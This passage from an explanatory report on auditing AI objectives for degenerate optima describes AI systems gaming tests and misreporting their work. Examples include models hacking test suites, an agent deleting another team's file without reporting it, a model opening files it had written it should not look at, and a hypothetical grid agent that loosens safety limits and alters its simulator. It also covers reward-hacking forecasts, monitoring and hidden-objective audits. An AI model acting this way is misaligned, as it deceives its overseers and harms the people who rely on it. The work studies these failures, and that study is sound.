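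The main test concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

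The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both overall figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. For an audit, the difference in how often the methods underestimate risk is probably more important than the difference in average error, because an underestimate makes a dangerous system look safe.

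Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of responses to each query and counted those that included an important keyword. Their forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether at least one query would produce the keyword in more than half of its responses. They also forecast the highest probability that a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions across 100,000 system prompts, with an average error of 0.05.

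The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries adapt to the model. An optimizer also adapts, because training makes whatever earns reward more common. The forecast therefore applies to more sampling, but it can be far too low for a system that learns. It also requires a test for the behaviour, so it can't cover a degenerate optimum that nobody has described.

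#### Outputs too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) studies an even more extreme version of this problem. Given an exactly specified distribution of inputs, its methods estimate how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular one, even if that would never show up in ordinary sampling.

One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the rare output is common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose one input in a billion produces the output, so estimating its rate by direct sampling would take billions of draws. Under the altered distribution, one input in ten produces it. If each of those inputs is 100 million times less likely under the original distribution, it counts as 10⁻⁸ of a case. A thousand draws from the altered distribution should include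 about 100 such inputs, which gives an estimate of 100 × 10⁻⁸ / 1,000, or one in a billion.

The method works only if the search for a good altered distribution finds some inputs that produce the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs the search often finds none, and the estimate is then zero, which an auditor could easily mistake for evidence of safety. An alternative is to transform the network's internal activations so that they are uncorrelated, then model them. But uncorrelated activations can still depend on each other, and the resulting estimates tend to be too high for rare events.

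The 2026 paper instead splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It sets score levels leading up to the event and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. Six steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a million, and each step is common enough to measure. The method requires a score that rises gradually, which some exploits lack. For example, the nine-line file that passes every SWE-bench test scores zero until it is complete.

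### Simulating a training run

Reinforcement learning can make a rare exploit common within a few hundred steps, so the exploit's probability isn't constant during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict when this will happen. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the reward.

They created two loopholes in a set of programming problems. In one, the task mentions a run_tests() function but doesn't show it, and a model can get full reward by writing its own version that passes. In the other, it can do so by passing only the examples shown in the problem, for instance by writing those answers directly into the code. A detector labels every output as correct, a hack, or other.

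How often a policy hacked before training was a poor predictor of onset, and some policies that hacked more often took longer to reach the 50% mark. Problem order, the number of outputs per problem and the learning rate all changed the result, and repeated runs with identical settings also differed. An audit that measures only how often a model uses an exploit before training can therefore rank training plans in the wrong order.

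#### The simulator

SimHack doesn't represent the model's billions of weights. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it

- selects the problems that the training plan would use,
- randomly draws the labels of the outputs from their probabilities,
- updates the probabilities for all the problems, including those it didn't select.

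In simplified form, if S is the table of probabilities and B the batch of labels, the update is

new S ∝ α(B) × S + β(B).

The factor α strengthens or weakens existing behaviours, and β adds changes that spread from one problem to others. The simulator learns from real training runs how both depend on the batch. It applies the updates to the log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.

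Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and hacks it 2% of the time. Among 16 outputs, the chance of at least one hack is 28%. If a hack appears and the update adds 1 to the logarithm of its odds relative to the "other" category, its probability rises from 2% to 5.3%, which makes the next hack more likely. With 64 outputs, the chance of at least one hack at the first step is 73%. This may be why hacking began earlier in the real runs with more outputs per problem.

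#### Predictions for a larger model

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs, which took about 9,000 hours of processor time. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, all with the same settings. They then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model under eight sets of settings and compared the predictions with ten real runs for each set.

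The simulator's predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 means the same order. Estimating the onset from five real runs of the larger model with the same settings gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator could do better than real runs partly because it can repeat each run 100 times, while the median of five real runs depends heavily on chance.

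For one of the eight settings, both methods had an error of exactly zero. When hacking never reaches 50%, Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset, so the runs in this setting probably never reached 50%. Without this setting, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. The simulator did less well at predicting early onsets. For the step by which 20% of runs have reached onset, it scored worse than the five real runs in three of the remaining seven settings. A developer who wants to stop training safely needs this earlier step more than the median.

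They also used the simulator to choose between orders of training problems. Four orders chosen this way delayed the actual onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard ones. Models trained in these orders also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. One of the standard orders, starting with the easiest problems, led to earlier onset than many of the others. The ten small runs used to fit the simulator cost about as much as three runs of the larger model, so the method saves money when a developer has more than a few plans to compare.

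These results depend on a loophole that Deng and colleagues knew about and could detect. The simulator has no category for an exploit that nobody has labelled, and a more capable model might find one that the small model never used. The larger model also came from the same family as the smaller one and had only about seven times as many parameters.

The method also requires data from the larger model. For the first loophole, the starting probabilities came from 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems, or about a million outputs. If a hack never appears in the sample for a problem, the simulator assigns it a small positive probability so that its logarithm is defined. The forecast for a very rare exploit may therefore depend partly on that arbitrary value.

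### Conditions for each forecast

| Method | What it predicts | Range of the tests | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n reward curve | Average gold reward at a larger n | Formula chosen with n up to 1,000, then tested up to 60,000 | The proxy, the search method and the shape of the curve |
| Reinforcement learning reward curve | Average gold reward after more training | Larger KL divergences than those used for the fit | The proxy, the training method and the policy's inability to manipulate the proxy |
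| Preference-data ceiling | The largest possible average gain in gold reward | 600 to 300,000 comparisons, up to 8,192 responses per prompt | Bell-shaped gold rewards and the way preferences carry over between prompts |
| Score-tail fit | The best proxy score at a larger n | Tail shapes in samples of 5,000 | The process that generates outputs, the scorer and the bell-shaped tail |
| Extreme-value forecast | The highest probability of a named behaviour among many queries | 100 to 1,000 queries used to predict 10,000 to 90,000 | The model, the behaviour, the distribution of queries and the Gumbel-shaped tail |
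| Training simulation | The step at which half of the outputs use a known exploit | Models with 0.6 billion parameters used to predict ones with 4 billion | The problems, the loophole, the detector and the way hacking spreads |

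## Why a weak search can miss what a strong optimizer finds

All the forecasts in the previous section assume that a stronger optimizer does the same thing as a weaker one, only more of it. A weak search can miss a harmful optimum because the optimum is rare among the outcomes sampled, lies outside the range the search can produce, or takes skill to reach that the search lacks. A larger search budget reliably fixes only the first of these problems.

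### Rare, out of range or too difficult

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is degenerate and outscores everything else. The earlier formula for a rare exploit gives these chances of finding one by random draws:

| Draws | Chance of finding a degenerate candidate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

A system that picks the best of 100,000 candidates will probably return a degenerate outcome that an auditor who samples only 100 would almost certainly miss.

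A search cannot find degenerate candidates outside its range, however many draws it makes. This was the case for the clinic search, which could only reorder patients. The problem is hard to notice from the results, because extra draws turn up nothing whether the range is too narrow or the objective is sound. To reach these candidates, the auditor has to add variables, allow more actions or start from a different distribution.

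Skill matters most when an exploit needs many correct steps and earns nothing until the last one. Suppose an exploit takes 12 steps, and a searcher gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the exploit |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 60% | 1 in 460 |
| 90% | 1 in 3.5 |

The least skilled searcher has only about a 5% chance of completing the exploit in 100,000 attempts, while the most skilled will probably do it within three. A figure such as "one in 100,000" therefore depends on both the exploit and the searcher. The table also shows how steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden change in behaviour. Someone who tested only the least skilled searcher would probably see no exploits, but doubling that searcher's success rate at each step makes the exploit about 4,000 times more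 likely on any given attempt.

### Abrupt changes with capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for sudden changes of this kind by training agents of different ability on the same flawed objective. They used four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agent's network, its training time, how finely it could choose its actions and how much noise its observations contained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a certain level, which the paper calls a phase transition.

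One traffic experiment rewarded high average speed, although the true aim was short journeys. Small networks let cars merge sensibly onto a highway. Larger ones kept cars stopped on the ramp so the highway traffic could keep moving fast. An auditor who had tested only a small network could easily have approved average speed as an objective.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), who also worked on the Auditor exploit detector described earlier, compared language models of different sizes in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen coding models by reinforcement learning, rewarding the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite. The suite had three loopholes, one of which was to return an object that compares as equal to anything a test checks it against. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and less than 10% on the complete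 one.

They also asked each model about a fixed set of hacks. The last column below gives the share of these hacks for which the model could recognise that the solution fails the task, predict that the tests would accept it, and explain why.

| Model size (parameters) | Solutions that were hacks | Hacks the model could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

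An audit with the smallest model would have badly underestimated the problem for the larger ones. Beigi and colleagues describe the pattern as threshold-like, but a steady rise fits the hack rates about as well. The rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling of model size between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and by 17 points from 7 to 14 billion. The comparison may also mix models with and without instruction training. The 14-billion model had received it, but the 7-billion model's score of 62% matches the one reported for a version without it, and instruction training raised that score to 74%.

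The change during training is better evidence of abruptness. The 14-billion-parameter model's hack rate did not stay at or above 25% until about step 164, then climbed to around 65%. From about step 103, the model could often explain how the exploits worked when asked. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of solutions were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was 37% if the model could explain many of the known hacks, but 5% if it could explain few. An auditor who only counts hacks could therefore approve a model shortly before its behaviour changes. Asking the model about exploits gives earlier warning, but requires a collection of known hacks.

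### When the proxy's errors have a heavy tail

Developers often penalise KL divergence from the starting policy during training, expecting that a policy that stays close to it can't go far wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. In that case, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with arbitrarily small KL divergence and no gain in intended value.

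An example shows why. Suppose the proxy score is the intended value plus an independent error, and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. The average error is 2, but among outputs with errors above t, the average is 2t. Take a policy that nearly always behaves as before, but with a small probability ε picks one of the outputs with errors above t. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most

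ε · log(t²),

and its average proxy score rises by ε(2t − 2). The logarithm grows far more slowly than t, so the policy can use a higher t and a smaller ε to gain more score at less divergence. With ε = 1/√t:

| Threshold t | Share of ordinary outputs above t | ε | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Rise in average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 thousand | 0.1 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 0.18 | 200 |
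| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.028 | 2,000 |

The error is independent of the intended value, so outputs with huge errors are no better on average than any others, and all the extra score is error. If the proxy score were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.028 nats could raise its average by at most 0.24 standard deviations, by the same inequality that limits gains from preference data.

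An auditor who samples from the starting policy has practically no chance of seeing the one-in-a-trillion outputs in the last row. Ordinary reinforcement learning would struggle to find them too, because it also learns from samples. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training reaches them. To find these outputs, an optimizer would need something more, such as a score that rises steadily as it gets closer to them or enough understanding of the proxy to construct a high-scoring output directly.

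The result doesn't by itself imply a disaster, because the policy in the last row behaves normally 999 times in 1,000, so the average harm is small unless the remaining outputs do enormous damage. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. But they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world data, so future sources of reward may have them.

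### An argument about every fixed objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a much broader claim. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe when it pursues almost any objective that scores outcomes and that the designer fixed in advance. The claim covers objectives written in code and objectives learned from human preferences. It rests on these premises:

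- The agent knows how its environment responds to every policy, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The designer settles the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, so the proxy can't depend on which outcomes turn out to be possible.
- The true value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, or about which outcomes the agent can bring about.
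- A policy chosen without any information does much better than a capable agent that optimises an unrelated objective. These two reference points resemble the baseline and orthogonal values used earlier to grade harm.

Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two reference points.

#### Attainability and the information bound

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. An outcome here is a whole history of future observations, so any particular one is very unlikely to be attainable. The designer therefore needs a proxy that favours good outcomes among whichever ones turn out to be possible, rather than a description of one good outcome for the agent to produce.

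The main theorem turns this into a minimum amount of information. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let v be the value of optimising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. To keep performance at or above V†, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · D(V†, v)

bits of information about the true values, where

D(a, b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

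D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, measured in bits. If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an average attainability of one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. Asking someone which of two preselected outcomes is better yields at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. The largest dataset in the preference-data experiment described earlier had 300,000 comparisons.

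#### The proof in a small case

Marklund and colleagues also prove the bound for a toy world, where the reasoning is easier to follow. This world has infinitely many outcomes, each with a one in a thousand chance of being safe and a one in a million chance of being attainable. Safe outcomes are worth 1 and unsafe ones 0.

One way to generate such a world is to divide the outcomes at random into a million groups and then draw one group. Only the outcomes in that group are attainable. The agent sees which group was drawn and picks the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. The designer has to write the proxy before the draw, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in a large share of the groups.

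If the designer has no information about a group, its top outcome is safe one time in 1,000. Raising that to one time in two takes at least D(0.5, 0.001), or roughly 4 bits, of information about the values in that group. Knowing about one group doesn't help with another, so the requirements add up to about 4 million bits. Because D is convex, concentrating on some groups and neglecting the rest takes at least as much information for the same average safety.

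The toy model assumes that a randomly chosen policy is more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen outcome. These probabilities can differ freely because the model has infinitely many policies and outcomes. In a finite world, the gap would appear if very many policies led to the same few uneventful outcomes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will almost certainly fall over and lie there, whatever its exact movements. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world so that nobody could live in it.

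#### An agent that runs a power grid

In a more realistic example, a coding agent maintains the software for a utility company's power grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns, and modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. The measured performance is now excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

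An agent making random changes would probably never get one accepted. The failure requires an agent that can write acceptable code, work out what triggers most outages and see that the simulator would expose the change. A weaker agent used for an audit might do none of this, or it might reduce outages honestly by fixing simple bugs.

Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

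#### Why limited capability can help

A proxy that leads to catastrophe under strong optimization can still be useful under weak optimization. To show this, the paper considers an agent that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the best uninformed policies).

A larger λ means stronger optimization. With any positive amount of information, some proxy and some λ let the agent do better than every uninformed policy. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in actual performance, so that there is something to select. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law.

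The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right λ, and the improvement could be tiny. But it does make a successful trial harder to interpret, because a weak audit search may fall in the range where a dangerous proxy and a sound one both improve outcomes. Best-of-eight sampling fell in that range in Wahi's five-output example.

#### How realistic the premises are

The least realistic premise is that values are independent. Anyone who knows that a blackout in March is bad can infer that a blackout in April is bad too, but under this premise they would learn nothing about April. People can describe what they want in a few sentences largely because values generalise from one case to similar ones.

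Marklund and colleagues offer a partial answer. They divide outcomes into cells and assume that all the outcomes in a cell have the same value, while the values of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the attainability of a cell. They argue that p could be just as small as before. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same circumstances, and the agent's actions have deterministic results, having many outcomes doesn't make the cell easier to reach.

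This condition is plausible for narrow cells but not for broad ones. No manager could make the clinic's day follow one particular minute-by-minute history, but on almost any day the doctor can treat everybody fully in one of countless ways. If the most attainable cell can be reached half the time, the requirement in the earlier example falls from 4 billion bits to about 8 bits. The argument depends on whether human values split the possible futures into a few broad cells or billions of narrow ones. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

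The theorem also applies only to exact maximisers. Developers usually stop training early, penalise distance from the starting model, or do both, and then deploy a system with fixed weights. Such a system may not explicitly maximise anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when it is safe. An imperfect optimizer could stay in the beneficial range, or leave it slowly enough for people to notice.

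The premise that the designer fixes the proxy in advance is easier to avoid. The designer can correct the agent while watching it, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Both methods let the designer provide the required information over time. This works only if the corrections arrive before any irreversible harm.

If all the premises held, almost every objective that people could feasibly specify would have a catastrophic optimum, so no audit could show that a fixed objective was safe for an agent of unlimited capability. The assumption about generalisation seems too doubtful to support that conclusion, but the mechanism is still a good reason to distrust results from weak agents.

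### Evidence that points the other way

Many degenerate optima are easy to find, such as the clinic's one-patient schedule and the small controllers that blocked the other robot in the maze. A weak search takes little effort and can catch failures like these, so it makes sense to run one before a stronger search.

More capable models don't always cheat more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden piece of text. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried to get round the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the stronger models were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones. AISI attributes the differences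 more to how developers trained the models than to the models' ability.

Other tests have found the opposite. The US standards agency NIST describes versions of common benchmarks that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable models generally cheated more often. The difference between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Greater ability helps a model find a way to cheat, but if the task can be solved honestly, it also helps the model do that, which leaves less reason to cheat.

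Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure robust, but the gap is still a warning that a flawed grader's score can be a very poor measure of the work.

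### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, had results for 20 models on a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and a model's rate is the average share of its runs in which it cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

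The rates for the four OpenAI and Gemini 4 models below come from Gray Swan's page. The other four come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on the same test.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
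| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest cheating rates. These companies also make some of the most capable models, so the ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheating simply increases with ability.

CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives much higher rates. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes ten task categories, from mathematics to professional work, each with a planted shortcut such as an existing solution. The instructions don't expressly forbid the shortcut. In the results Infobae reported in September, OpenAI's Astra had the lowest rate, 48.2%, and Grok 4.6 the highest, 81.5%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports other results, with 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini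 and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. The two sets cover different models and their lowest rates are far apart, so it is safer to compare models only within each set.

A single average also hides large differences between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of scenarios involving knowledge work, such as writing reports. An auditor who tested only games would have concluded that the model rarely cheats.

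### Inclination and ability

A cheating rate measures what a model does when nobody asks it to cheat or rewards it for cheating. An optimizer that pursues the objective directly may find much more. The rate combines how often the model finds an exploit with how often it uses one that it has found:

cheating rate = P(finds an exploit) × P(uses it, having found it).

Suppose a weak model finds an exploit in 10% of runs and uses 80% of those it finds, while a strong model finds an exploit in 90% of runs and uses 1% of them. Their cheating rates are 8% and 0.9%, so the strong model looks far safer. If training on the proxy then teaches both models to use every exploit they find, the weak model's rate rises to 10% and the strong model's to 90%.

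A few words of instruction can change how inclined an agent is to cheat. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" are sometimes effective against the problem. Instructions can also encourage cheating, as when Wang and colleagues told BenchJack's agent to score highly without doing the tasks.

A model may also recognise that an exploit is wrong and use it anyway. Infobae describes a Claude Opus model that failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's designs. The model wrote that it shouldn't look at them, then opened the file in its next action.

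The experiments by Beigi and colleagues most clearly separate a model's inclination to hack from its ability to do so. They took a 14-billion-parameter model that was hacking about 40% of the time and began rewarding it for passing the complete test suite, which its hacks couldn't do. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The model then looked almost harmless, but it could still explain about 73% of the known hacks, nearly the same share as before. When the original reward returned, the optimizer could use that knowledge, and the hack rate was back at 25% after 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

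An auditor who wants to know what a strong optimizer would find should tell the searching model to exploit the objective, or train it on the proxy score. Even then, the search can find only exploits within that model's ability. According to Help Net Security, AISI warns that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or try harder to hide what they do.

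## What a search that finds nothing shows, and what repair achieves

Suppose an auditor searches an objective as hard as the budget allows and finds no degenerate optimum. It is easiest to work out what this null result rules out when the search is random sampling. If a share p of all outputs is degenerate, n independent draws miss them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor can rule out any p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. For large n, the cutoff is close to

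p = 3/n,

because (1 − p)ⁿ is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean draws, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.03% of outputs are degenerate, or about one in 3,300.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero events don't show a treatment to be harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. This matters in an audit too, because if the auditor's judge recognises only half of the degenerate outputs, the bound doubles to 6/n.

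The bound also provides much less assurance when an optimizer selects among outputs. If the true rate is 0.03% and degenerate outputs outscore all others, a system that keeps the best of 10,000 draws returns a degenerate output 95% of the time. To be confident that best-of-n does so less than 1% of the time, the auditor needs about 300n clean draws, which is 3 million for best-of-10,000.

Training can concentrate on rare outputs even more efficiently. Moving all the probability onto 0.03% of the starting distribution takes 8.1 nats, less than the roughly 10 that OpenAI reported for reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization. The rule of three can't predict whether training will concentrate on those outputs. It also doesn't apply to 10,000 candidates from an evolutionary search, because each candidate depends on earlier ones.

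### Defences that only stopped the attack

Research on image classifiers has a long record of misleading null results. An adversarial example is an image with changes that are too small to notice but make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient. Many researchers have proposed defences and reported that strong attacks mostly failed against them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they stalled attacks by making the gradient useless but left the adversarial examples in place. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

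One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. Its inventors designed an attack for it, but the classifier still labelled 50% of images correctly. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when running the classifier but calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation. Accuracy fell to zero under the same limit on changes to the image.

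Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over those choices was enough to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed for reasons of its own. Most have a natural equivalent in an audit search:

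| Sign in an attack on a classifier | Equivalent in an audit search |
|---|---|
| A single step works better than many steps | A short search reaches a higher score than a long one |
| An attack without the gradient beats one that uses it | A search that sees only scores beats one that also reads the weights or code |
| Unlimited changes to the image still don't always fool the classifier | A search with no restrictions fails to reach scores known to be possible |
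| Random sampling finds examples that the gradient attack misses | Random sampling finds exploits that the directed search misses |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't help | Allowing more actions doesn't raise the top score |

The gradient search on the Qwen process reward model had a similar symptom. It ended with a lower reward than it started with, but reinforcement learning later fully exploited the same model.

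Passing these checks doesn't prove that a search worked. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of obfuscation don't show them. They also found that, four years after the original warning, defences based on random noise often still owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients.

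### Using weaker agents as a guide

Random testing can also miss failures because they are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a self-driving car for which one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. By the rule of three, showing that accidents are rarer than one per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles of accident-free driving.

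Their alternative uses failures from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. A neural network learns from these failures to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition, such as the shape of a race track. The search then draws many starting conditions, runs the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

They tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. These are the median results for five agents in each task:

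| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes, guided search | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Training the humanoid took about 300,000 episodes. Random testing would need more episodes than that for a 95% chance of finding even one failure. In another test, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The guided method selected an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose.

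The predictor can also guide importance sampling, described earlier, to estimate how often failures occur. With it, estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. If the predictor badly underestimates the probability of some kind of failure, the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside it, which at worst doubles the number of episodes.

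All this depends on weaker and stronger agents failing in related ways. The predictor only has to rank conditions by risk, not estimate how often the final agent fails. But if the final agent fails in entirely new ways, the predictor has no data from which to learn them.

That is a serious limitation when looking for degenerate optima. Weaker agents were useful in these experiments because they failed more often, but weaker optimizers often exploit an objective less. In the traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues, for example, a predictor trained on the small networks would have had no examples of blocked ramps.

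### Making a null result stronger

An auditor can test the search itself by planting known defects and counting how many it finds. This share is the search's recall, and it determines how much a null result should change the auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the objective has a degenerate optimum:

| Recall | Chance of a degenerate optimum after a null result |
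|---|---|
| 15% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

Measuring high recall takes many planted defects. If the search finds all 30 planted defects, then by the rule of three, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that recall is at least 99% would take about 300 planted defects, all of them found.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic shows how much recall can depend on access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective, and the fastest needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, spent more than 70 researcher-hours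 without finding the objective and identified fewer than 15% of the resulting behaviours.

Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. The three successful teams all found artificial documents in the training data that described the reward models' supposed errors, and a natural defect might leave no such documents. One team succeeded partly because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same invented names. Recall on planted defects also can't measure how well a search finds kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant. The planted-bias test for reward models has the same limit.

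Using several search methods helps if they miss different failures. Athalye and colleagues recommend recording, for each image, whether any attack succeeded. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on 50 of 100 images. If they succeed on different images, the classifier can be fooled on all 100, although the average success rate is 50%. An auditor can likewise record, for each prompt or task, whether any search method succeeded.

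The overlap between two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many exploits both have missed. Suppose one search finds 20 exploits, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second search found half of the first one's exploits, so it may have found about half of all exploits, which would put the total at 30. The two searches found 25 between them, leaving about five. This assumes that the searches are independent, and if they tend to miss the same exploits, as two language models often will, the estimate is too low. The method also works only when the searches find something, so after a null result the auditor can apply it only to planted or minor defects.

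The third option is to raise the budget until new finds level off. A standard estimate, due to the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is that the share of future draws that will show something new is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws).

If 1,000 random draws turn up eight kinds of exploit, and three of these appear only once, about 0.3% of further draws should show a new kind. When this estimate is close to zero, more of the same sampling is probably not worth the money. But a search can also stop finding new kinds because its range is too narrow or because the searcher lacks the skill to find them, like the least skilled searcher in the earlier example of a 12-step exploit.

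### What happens after a repair

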